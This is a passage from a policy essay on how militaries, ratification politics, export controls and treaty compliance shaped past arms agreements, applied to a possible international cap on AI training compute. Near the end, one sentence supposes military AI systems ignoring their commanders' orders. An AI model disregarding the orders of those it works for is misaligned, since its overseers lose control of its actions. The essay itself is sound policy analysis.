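The chiefs doubted that the treaty met the first condition. The Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons, and the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere, whereas the Soviets could catch up in small weapons by testing underground. But the chiefs had never much wanted the most powerful bombs, which the treaty would prevent the United States from developing. They also hoped that the treaty would deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and judged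 that these benefits outweighed the technical losses.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff attached four safeguards to their support for the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly, and better detection of Soviet violations. They worried most that "euphoria" about the treaty would lead the West to spend less on defence.

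John F. Kennedy promised the safeguards in a letter to the Senate's party leaders on 10 September 1963. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the letter was instrumental in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader. Two weeks later the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19. The safeguards worked much like the ratification premium, the concessions that later presidents made to win over hawkish senators, except that the armed forces demanded them.

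The resulting treaty, the 1963 test ban, did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) recounts that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate the ban could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. In 1971 a Pentagon official credited underground tests with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the National Security Archive concludes that it helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine.

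Not all of the safeguards lasted. In 1976 Gerald Ford weakened the promise to stay ready for atmospheric testing, and in 1993, when nobody seriously expected to need that readiness, Congress barred spending on it.

### The chiefs against the landmine ban

In 1997, opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff helped keep the United States out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. President Bill Clinton had called in 1994 for eliminating these mines, and he wanted to sign. American negotiators in Oslo asked for time to phase out the mines (until 2006 in Korea) and permission to keep those that protect anti-tank mines from enemy soldiers.

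The Pentagon based its case for keeping mines mainly on Korea. About 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, and Seoul was only 27 miles from the border zone. Mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived, and Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, pointed out that no civilians lived where the army had laid them. The other governments refused both American requests. On 17 September, Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, and thanked the chiefs for changing their position three times to seek a compromise.

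Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines* quotes a retired four-star general's explanation that "he couldn't take on the Chiefs." The magazine thought the Senate would never have ratified the treaty over the Chiefs' objections.

Other officers rejected the Pentagon's case. In 1996, James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded American forces in South Korea in the 1970s, and fourteen other retired commanders called for a ban on antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997) supported them with old Army documents. Mines had caused a third of the Army's casualties in Vietnam, and by 1969 about 90 percent of the components in mines used against American troops there were American-made. During the Korean War, the enemy captured 100,000 mines from one American shipment of 120,000.

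Human Rights Watch was campaigning for the ban, and a marked minefield on a fortified border is quite different from the war in Vietnam. But the retired commanders show that military experts disagreed, even about Korea. They could also dissent publicly without risking their careers, unlike serving officers.

For many years the United States behaved almost like a member of the Mine Ban Treaty without joining it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the country produced no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, although it began sending some to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographic limits on using mines and let regional commanders authorise their use. His memo (Department of War, 2025) gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs 45 days to report on what the forces lacked, but it already stated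 that the new policy should have no geographic limits. In this case a civilian decided to loosen the rules before the officers had reported.

### Why the chiefs' support is necessary but not sufficient

The landmine case, the usual evidence that an American president needs the Joint Chiefs' support to ratify an arms treaty, is incomplete because Clinton never submitted the treaty to the Senate for a vote. Presidents probably avoid a vote when they expect the chiefs to object, so the claim is rarely tested directly.

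The support of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has not always been enough to get a treaty ratified. In 1999 their chairman, Henry Shelton, testified that the chiefs backed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty along with an updated set of safeguards, and the Senate still rejected it. They had also given cautious support to SALT II, which Carter withdrew from Senate consideration. Senators can discount the chiefs' opinion if they distrust the president or the treaty's verification, or ignore it for partisan reasons.

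Presidents can influence military opinion by choosing who gives it. Kennedy made Maxwell Taylor, a general he trusted, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1962. In August 1963 he replaced the head of the navy, George Anderson, who had clashed with Defense Secretary McNamara. At the test ban hearings, Senator Richard Russell asked Taylor whether superiors had put any "arm-twisting" pressure on the chiefs. Taylor answered "No, sir; definitely not", according to Time, though he might well have said the same if they had been pressured.

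Donald Trump dismissed Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in February 2025, before his term ended. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. A president who wanted support for an arms treaty could use the same power, though neither of these changes concerned one.

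A president can gain only so much support for arms limits by appointing military chiefs who favor them. Senators routinely ask nominees to promise to give their personal views, even when these differ from the administration's. And if senators believe a president picked the chiefs to agree, they learn as little about a treaty from the chiefs' support as from a dovish president's signature.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

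The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped write it, joined it, and violated it until the country dissolved. The evidence suggests a more complicated explanation than the Soviet army defying its political leaders.

Soviet leaders approved their country's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Central Committee of the Communist Party agreed to a huge expansion of the programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Inspectors had no right to look for any of this because American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification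 from the British draft of the convention.

Soviet biologists had their own reasons to want the biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how far Soviet biology had fallen behind and argues that biologists used military needs to bring genetic engineering into Soviet laboratories. This fits Sagan's model closely. But Zilinskas also considers foreign threats, and the Soviet documents on the decision remain secret.

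Another possibility is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. American agencies had sent false messages through a double agent, suggesting that the United States had kept a secret programme after renouncing biological weapons in 1969. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history allows that the messages may have strengthened Soviet suspicions, according to a review in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials that the messages did not affect the decision.

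A small group of senior scientists, General Staff officers and officials of the Military Industrial Commission kept the programme going for decades. After a laboratory director defected in 1989, American and British officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. But military officials also regularly lied to him, and his hold on power was weakening by then.

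Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and promised to abolish it. Leitenberg reports that Yeltsin never dismissed the officials who had run it, and that Russian negotiators then stalled an agreement to open the military laboratories until the talks ended in 1996. Those laboratories are still closed to outsiders. In Putnam's terms, the case began as voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break an agreement, but by Yeltsin's time it looked more like involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot secure the domestic support needed to keep one.

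### When new leaders end a programme

South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, had more success. His country had built six nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s. He asked for a report on dismantling them as soon as he took office in September 1989, and then had them destroyed. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons.

De Klerk later said that South Africa built its nuclear weapons because of the Soviet threat and gave them up because that threat had disappeared. Sagan doubts both claims. South African scientists began research on nuclear explosives in 1971 and tested a scale model in May 1974, more than a year before Cuban troops intervened in Angola. The nuclear and mining industries had promoted the project, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. De Klerk also ordered the report two months before the Berlin Wall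 fell. The government burned the records before revealing that the programme had existed, which suggests to Sagan that it feared what the African National Congress might inherit.

But a ceasefire in Angola and an agreement on Namibia's independence had already reduced the threat by September 1989. Both explanations may be right, and the threat may have eased enough for a leader to act on domestic reasons.

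Argentina and Brazil both had active nuclear programmes under military rule. Civilians took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and in 1990 the two governments jointly renounced nuclear weapons. Sagan argues that a reduced threat cannot explain the renunciation, since Argentina had lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. He follows Solingen in crediting the new governments' export-minded supporters. But the two military governments had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, so the rivalry had begun to ease before the generals left. Argentina did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1995, and Brazil waited until 1998.

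The contrast between de Klerk and Yeltsin may be due partly to the size of their weapons programs. Six devices are much easier to account for than dozens of laboratories, and any legitimate vaccine plant can do some of the laboratories' work. De Klerk also made sure his order was carried out, whereas Yeltsin left the same officials in charge.

### How strong is this evidence?

Nearly all the evidence comes from case studies, and scholars have returned to these cases because something dramatic happened in them. Cases in which officers privately persuaded a leader not to open negotiations leave few records. The evidence is good enough to show that armed forces can win concessions in return for supporting a treaty, and that weapons programmes can survive one, but not to show how often either happens.

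Cross-national studies of ratification rarely measure civil-military relations. A president's deference to generals is harder to measure than elections or warheads, and it can't be inferred from a constitution. Way and Weeks come closest in their work on personalist dictators, but control of the security forces is only one part of their measure, and they studied the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Their results can't isolate the effect of military influence on whether a state accepts a treaty.

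### When the armed forces are customers

Governments owned the nuclear weapons laboratories and knew more about the technology than anyone else. But companies develop the leading AI models and sell them to many kinds of customer, including armed forces. If a senator asked military chiefs whether a rival could hide a large training run, the chiefs might have to consult the developers, who would have their own reasons to oppose a cap.

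The chiefs would still judge the military effects of a limit, and their 1963 conditions suggest what they might ask. A cap that froze an American lead would satisfy the first condition, but Chinese officers would probably object to it for that reason. The second condition looks harder to meet. The chiefs could tolerate some secret Soviet tests because each side already had a large arsenal. If one hidden training run could produce a decisive advantage, they would need much more trust in the verification.

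They might also ask for similar safeguards. The right-hand column below is a guess at what these would be.

| Safeguard in 1963 | Possible equivalent under a compute cap |
|---|---|
| Aggressive underground testing | More military AI work below the cap |
| Well-funded weapons laboratories | Public money for teams able to train larger models |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests | Spare chips and data centres in case the treaty failed |
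| Better detection of Soviet violations | More intelligence on foreign data centres |

Better detection would help the treaty, but spare data centres could wreck it, because a rival would see them as preparation to break out of its limits. Spare data centres would also conflict with the inspection and withdrawal rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Military AI work could be easier to conceal than missiles. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organisation, could pass as civilian because biology has so many civilian uses, and a military training run in a commercial data centre would look much like any other. But an army that buys its models from companies would need their staff to help it cheat, so more people could reveal the secret.

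Armed forces already resist some limits on how they use AI. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in September that US and Russian opposition made agreement on international rules for autonomous weapons doubtful. A cap on training is different because it would leave officers with the models they already had, and few of them have careers that depend on training new ones. Developers' careers do depend on it, and like the Soviet biologists they could argue that national defence requires their work.

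Several of the retired generals who opposed landmines had seen American mines kill American soldiers. A commander whose AI systems ignored orders could come to favour a limit on AI for much the same reason.

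## What makes a state restrict its own firms' exports?

A compute cap would mostly restrict private companies, so a government that accepted one would have to stop them from doing profitable business. Governments already do this when they restrict exports of dual-use technology. The exporter loses sales, and the country gains security only if other suppliers also refuse to sell. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) argues that unilateral controls work only when the item gives a military or intelligence advantage that buyers can't easily find elsewhere. It says that other unilateral controls damage the country's own industry and encourage foreign companies to make the product.

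Suppose the United States and an ally both make a machine that a rival's army wants. If both sell it, each earns 10. If only one sells it, that country takes the other's customers and earns 20. If neither sells it, the rival goes without, which is worth 30 to the United States but 15 to the ally, because the ally feels less threatened.

| | Ally withholds | Ally sells |
|---|---|---|
| United States withholds | US 30, ally 15 | US 0, ally 20 |
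| United States sells | US 20, ally 0 | US 10, ally 10 |

The ally does better by selling, whatever the United States does. The United States would rather withhold, but only if the ally does too. If the United States withholds, the threat of a penalty or the offer of a reward worth more than 5 should lead the ally to withhold as well. Both countries would then be better off than if both had sold. But the ally's exporter would bear most of the loss, so it would have the most reason to lobby.

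### CoCom, Wassenaar and Resolution 1540

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of sensitive technology, and members could ask for exceptions to sell listed items. CoCom was never a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as an informal agreement, which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

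During the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, members of CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated export controls, requested thousands of exceptions a year to its rules. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment in violation of the rules. The machines that Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state-owned firm sold helped the Soviet Union build submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track.

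American penalties did not always work. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions that also covered foreign companies' exports to the Soviet Union. European governments were furious and told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, requires even less. Its 42 members keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and tell one another about exports, but each decides for itself what to sell. Russia, a member, has obstructed updates to the list, and China is not a member.

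Only UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) creates a legal duty. It requires every state to control exports and shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their delivery systems and related materials, and to punish violations. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the first three operative paragraphs, which include the export rules, are legally binding, while the rest carry only political weight.

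No legislature had to ratify the resolution, because UN members had already agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that most of the delegations involved had reservations about the Council making general law for all states.

In principle, the Council could impose a limit on AI the same way. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it, but if all five allowed it to pass, it would bind other states without a vote at home. An American president could support it without the votes of 67 senators but, as with an executive agreement, might need a new law to enforce it.

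The legal duty did not guarantee that states would act. A UN Security Council report (2011) from the committee that monitors the resolution found that implementation had improved since 2004 but that much work remained.

### Unwilling or unable?

*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, 2011) examines why states develop export controls against the spread of weapons. A state without them may not want them, or it may lack the licensing officers, customs staff and technical experts to run them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which. According to the International Peace Institute (2012), several governments complained that Resolution 1540 burdened their already strained capacities, but a government that did not want controls could make the same complaint.

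Having a law is also different from enforcing it. Klomp (2022), in *Shaping strategic arms trade controls*, scored each country separately on its laws and its enforcement, using factor analysis to find a few underlying patterns in more than sixty indicators of how strictly countries control strategic trade. Klomp then tested several economic and political theories with Bayesian model averaging, which combines the results of many possible models and gives more weight to those the data support.

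The scores for laws and for enforcement both depended mainly on the trade-off between national security and domestic economic interests. But economic factors explained most of the variation in laws, while enforcement had more to do with politics. These are associations between countries, so they can't show what would happen if a particular country's economy or politics changed. They do suggest that passing a law to implement an AI limit would be weak evidence of whether a government meant to inspect data centres.

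Some governments hesitate to adopt export controls because they expect them to slow economic growth. *Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls* (Jones and Karreth, 2010) tested this with data on high-technology trade with the United States and 15 European Union countries between the mid-1990s and 2008, and found no sign that trade suffered after countries adopted controls.

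That result warrants some caution, because the State Department commissioned the study to help it answer foreign governments' questions about the cost of controls, and because the countries with the most to lose may not have adopted controls. If the result is right, though, many governments held back because of a cost they overestimated.

Malaysia seems to have been unwilling, rather than unable, to control its exports. In 2004, news broke that a factory near Kuala Lumpur had made parts for Libya's nuclear programme as part of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Malaysia had little to gain in security from export controls and feared losing business. It did not adopt comprehensive controls until 2010. By then it had a new prime minister, Najib Razak, and could expect political and economic rewards, mainly from the United States. The change of leader and the expected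 rewards seem to have mattered more than any change in the country's administrative capacity.

Threats can also lead a state to restrict its firms' exports. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* argues that other countries sell fewer dual-use goods to states under American sanctions, partly because their leaders enforce controls more strictly and partly because companies see the trade as riskier. If so, companies might comply with an AI agreement backed by American sanctions even where their own government did little to enforce it.

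### How the United States brought in the Netherlands and Japan

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Very few firms lead the industry. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train leading AI models. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other chipmaking equipment.

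A 2018 law had given the president wide power over exports with no expiry date, so the American government could announce its first broad controls in October 2022 without a new vote in Congress. It still needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate, because their companies could otherwise sell China some of the equipment that American companies could no longer sell.

The Netherlands agreed to restrict exports only "under significant duress", a former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno. American law claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, a category that includes nearly all advanced chips. The official said Washington kept this power in the background because using it on allies would have caused too much diplomatic trouble. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment before the Japanese restrictions took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch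 ones that September.

ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, argued that China would eventually develop its own machines if it could not buy them. Washington also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines it had already sold, which would have broken the company's contracts. When American officials criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for its older machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved. Japan resisted extending the controls to chemicals, one of its major exports. The Biden administration eventually told its allies it was considering its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying China.

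The allies had a lot to lose, because China is the largest trading partner of Japan and Germany. Unlike the Soviet Union, China can also retaliate, and it has restricted exports of critical minerals in response to American controls. As a concession, Washington gave Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their factories in China with equipment below the most advanced level.

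### Nvidia and the president

Nvidia at first adapted to the controls by selling China the A800 and H800, slower versions of its best chips that stayed within the limits. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. When the government changed the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed another permitted chip, the H20. A company that can keep selling a slightly weaker product has less reason to fight a rule, but the rule also achieves less. AI developers would probably respond to a compute cap in the same way, by designing models just below it.

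| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, and licences needed for 43 more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of equipment | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Controls on the H20 and chip-design software | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Sales of both allowed again | Looser |
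| May 2026 | Licences granted for Nvidia's more powerful H200 | Looser |

The US president can block or allow chip exports to China without a vote in Congress. About four months after his administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, Donald Trump reportedly allowed them again in return for China relaxing its restrictions on critical minerals. An AI limit that relied on the same executive powers could end just as quickly.

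Nvidia had unusual access while the rules were changing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a personal relationship with Trump and publicly called the controls a failure in 2025. When Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026, Trump phoned him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

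It is less clear how much money the looser rules brought in. Roll Call reported in September 2026 that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia said the licences had not generated much interest.

Nvidia and its allies have had much less success in Congress. In March 2026, a House committee voted 42–0 for a bill that would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google urged congressional leaders to keep the Senate version out of the annual defence bill, arguing that it would make foreign customers distrust American products. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying. Another bill would apply American controls to equipment makers in allied countries that refused to adopt similar controls, and the Dutch government objected to it on ASML's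 behalf.

Support for the bills grew after news of an undisclosed relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding three chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Five days later, a senior House Republican released a text with tighter chip controls (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

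Industry concentration made it easier to regulate the companies, because there were only a handful of them, but it also let one of them take its case straight to the president. Members of Congress had their own reason to take a harder line, since demanding tougher controls on China carries little risk of looking weak. If the bills become law, a future president will find it harder to trade the controls away.

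### How many chips get through?

The United States wanted these controls and has a capable government, yet investigative journalists found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China during the early months of Trump's second term. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $1 billion would buy 2,000 clusters of the size that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require states to bring under inspection. The real number would be lower because smuggled chips cost more and many were newer models.

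Chips are small, and buyers can hide behind shell companies. American officials say Chinese and Russian buyers can set one up in days, while uncovering it may take years. In 2023, a Chinese company could also legally rent chips from a foreign cloud provider.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang admitted of computers containing Nvidia chips, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled." He said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. McGuire considers the number of diverted chips an open question (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

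Enforcing a cap at home would be easier in one respect, because a government would be inspecting data centres on its own territory. Enforcing an export control requires tracking chips through several countries after they are sold. But if some countries stayed outside the treaty, its members would also need export controls and would face the same smuggling problem.

### Restricting a rival or restricting yourself

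A government that stops its companies from arming a rival may have no interest in limiting itself. The Diplomat's *Why US Export Control Policy Matters* (2020) argues that governments usually use export controls to damage an opponent's defence industry and technology base, rather than to change its behaviour. American chip controls leave American companies free to buy the best chips and train any model they like. In 2023 the US government used a compute threshold to decide which investments in Chinese AI developers to ban, but it did not cap the compute that developers at home could use.

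In the United States, support for chip export controls doesn't imply support for binding limits on AI. Hawks in Congress want stricter chip controls, but hawks had to be won over with arms spending before they would support a nuclear treaty. The 42–0 committee vote is no evidence that any of those members would vote for a compute cap. The controls show that Washington can override one of its richest companies when legislators see a threat to national security, and that it can pressure reluctant allies. These abilities would be useful under a treaty, but they don't give the United States a reason to sign one.

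The objection is weaker for countries like Malaysia, which had no rival to harm. Resolution 1540 required them to restrict their own companies mainly for other countries' security, which is closer to what an AI limit would require of a state with no frontier developers but many data centres. Malaysia's experience suggests that such states may agree to limits in return for rewards, though this could take years.

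Washington could also bargain with its export controls. During the Cold War, some State Department officials wanted to ease technology controls to encourage Moscow to accept arms control. The exchange of H20 chips for minerals shows that a president can make such a trade with Beijing quickly, so Washington could offer to sell China chips if it accepted a cap. But members of Congress who support the controls would probably object, and China could keep any chips it had bought if the deal collapsed.

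The offer of American chips in exchange for a cap may also lose value over time. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how Chinese companies responded to a 2007 American rule restricting dual-use goods with military applications, comparing goods the rule covered with goods it narrowly excluded. Affected companies imported much less of the restricted goods, raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and filed 41.3 percent more patents. If Chinese chip companies are responding to the newer controls in the same way, Beijing will have less and less reason to accept the offer.

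## Does a state that accepts a limit keep to it?

Most governments appear to keep most of the treaties they join. The international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that this is normal. They think states that break treaties usually do so because the wording is vague, the government is too weak to carry out its promise, or social and economic changes are beyond its control. They treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption, because nobody could measure compliance with treaties in general. They recommend consultation, technical help and more openness rather than punishment. If they are right, the hardest part of limiting AI is getting states to accept a limit.

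Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that it means much. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She hears about as few mistakes at their concerts as in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose which treaties to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

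Treaty members can look restrained simply because states that don't want a weapon are more likely to join a ban on it. Political scientists call this a selection effect. Suppose a treaty banning some weapon is open to 100 states, of which 20 want the weapon and 80 don't. Seventy-five of the states that don't want it join, along with 5 that do, perhaps because an ally insists. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, so all 20 states that want the weapon still seek it. Then 5 of the 80 members seek it, about 6 percent, compared with 15 of the 20 outsiders, or 75 percent. Outsiders are twelve times as likely as members to seek the weapon, although the treaty changed no state's behaviour.

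### Deep treaties and cheating

Many arms agreements of the Cold War required little. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it stood. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter worked so hard to defend at home, would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985. Counting cruise missiles, it left room for 50 to 70 percent more nuclear weapons. Later treaties cut more. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) reduced the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and their warheads by 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues point out that the political system that had built the Soviet weapons soon collapsed, so it is hard to know how many Moscow would have kept without a treaty.

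They also argue that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts that CFC producers were already prepared to make. But patents for CFC substitutes surged after 1987, which suggests that the protocol did more than that.

Cheating on a deep treaty pays better, so deterring it takes a harsher punishment. In the example that Downs and colleagues use, two countries each charge 100 percent tariffs and agree to cut them. A country that secretly keeps its tariff high gains for one period, and then the other country abandons the deal for some number of periods. The treaty survives only if

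D − C ≤ (C − N)(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

In a model by Downs and colleagues, a country that cheats on a deal gains for one period, then loses the benefits of the deal for as long as the punishment lasts. The model assumes that a country values the next period 95 percent as much as the current one. Under that assumption, a punishment of two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent tariff cut, but even an endless punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

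With δ at 0.95, the sum in brackets never exceeds 19. The threat of cancelling the treaty therefore can't deter a state that would gain more from cheating once than from 19 periods of the treaty's benefits. A secret training run might be worth that much if the resulting model gave its owner a lasting military lead. In that case, other members would have to find the run before it finished.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent. According to Downs and colleagues, it was the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and also the one with the most compliance problems. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each displaced close to 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged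 it from responding to the ones officials knew about or suspected.

When governments agreed on larger cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. Under the old world trade rules, members had authorised retaliation only once, because the accused country could block it. The new rules made approval automatic unless every member objected.

### Constraining or screening

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked for the selection effect in a monetary treaty. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that governments that made this promise tended to keep it. Von Stein argued that researchers must allow for every reason a government had for accepting, including reasons they can't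 observe. After this adjustment, the promise itself seemed to have little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government may join because it already means to comply, and the treaty may still deter it from restricting payments in a later recession. They also argued that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions, and that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two results. The dispute shows how much an estimated treaty effect can depend on the choice of statistical model.

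### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has reduced proliferation. All but five of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

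A government that never wanted the bomb loses nothing by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it gets access to civilian nuclear technology. Another may want the bomb but join because its allies insist, and then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. Leaders with nuclear ambitions may also inherit a treaty that their predecessors ratified and be afraid to leave it. All three would claim never to have wanted a bomb, so a list of members doesn't show which is which.

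In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem by matching. They estimated from what is known about each country how likely it was to have ratified the NPT in a given year. They then paired cases that were very similar, including in this likelihood, but in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the invented example of 100 states, perfect matching would compare the 5 members that wanted the weapon with the 15 outsiders that wanted it, and would correctly show that the treaty had no effect.

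Fuhrmann and Lupu did find an effect for the real treaty. They estimated that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. If the yearly chance p stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of pursuing them at least once in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, or about 50 percent for a non-member and 11 percent for a member.

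Both assumptions may be wrong. Kaplow argues that the causes of proliferation have changed over time, so the yearly chance that a state pursues the bomb has probably changed too. Nuclear programmes also last for years. If the yearly figures include every year of a programme, and the same few states account for most of those years, the ten-year chances could be much closer to 7 percent for outsiders and 1 percent for members. Members would still be less likely to pursue the bomb, but the treaty would prevent far fewer programmes than the 50 percent figure implies.

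A more basic objection is that matching can account only for characteristics that researchers can observe, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that an unobserved factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their result, but a secret intention to build or not build a bomb could have one. CSIS still considers their study the most credible statistical answer, though it suggests that the question may never have a definite one.

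The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons also resembles a compute cap more closely for some states than for others. The closest match is a country that has no frontier AI developers and promises not to get any. The United States and China are among the five treaty members that were allowed to keep their nuclear weapons and promised instead to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Miller and Sagan (2009), in *Nuclear power without nuclear proliferation?*, note that many observers think the five have not kept that promise.

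### Do democracies keep their promises better?

Miller and Sagan report that non-democratic governments were responsible for every known or strongly suspected case of an NPT member starting a secret nuclear weapons programme. The cases are North Korea, South Korea, Libya, Iraq, Yugoslavia, Taiwan, Iran and Syria. Selection could explain part of this pattern, because several democracies that wanted nuclear weapons could have them without breaking the treaty. India and Israel never joined it, and the United States, Britain and France joined as recognised nuclear powers. Most dictatorships that joined never started a programme.

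Elections can also push a government towards breaking a treaty. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, models a government that answers to interest groups, some of which gain from compliance while others lose. Elections make politicians more responsive to these groups, but whether this favours compliance depends on which side has more votes and knows more about what the government is doing. AI companies would know far more than voters about how strictly officials were enforcing a compute cap, so a public that strongly favoured the cap might not notice if its government stopped checking compliance.

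Between 1980 and 2003, democracies with majoritarian elections or single-member districts were more likely to break world trade rules than those with proportional elections. A legislator who represents one district has a strong reason to protect its largest employer. The United States elects its House of Representatives from single-member districts, and a few of them contain much of its AI industry.

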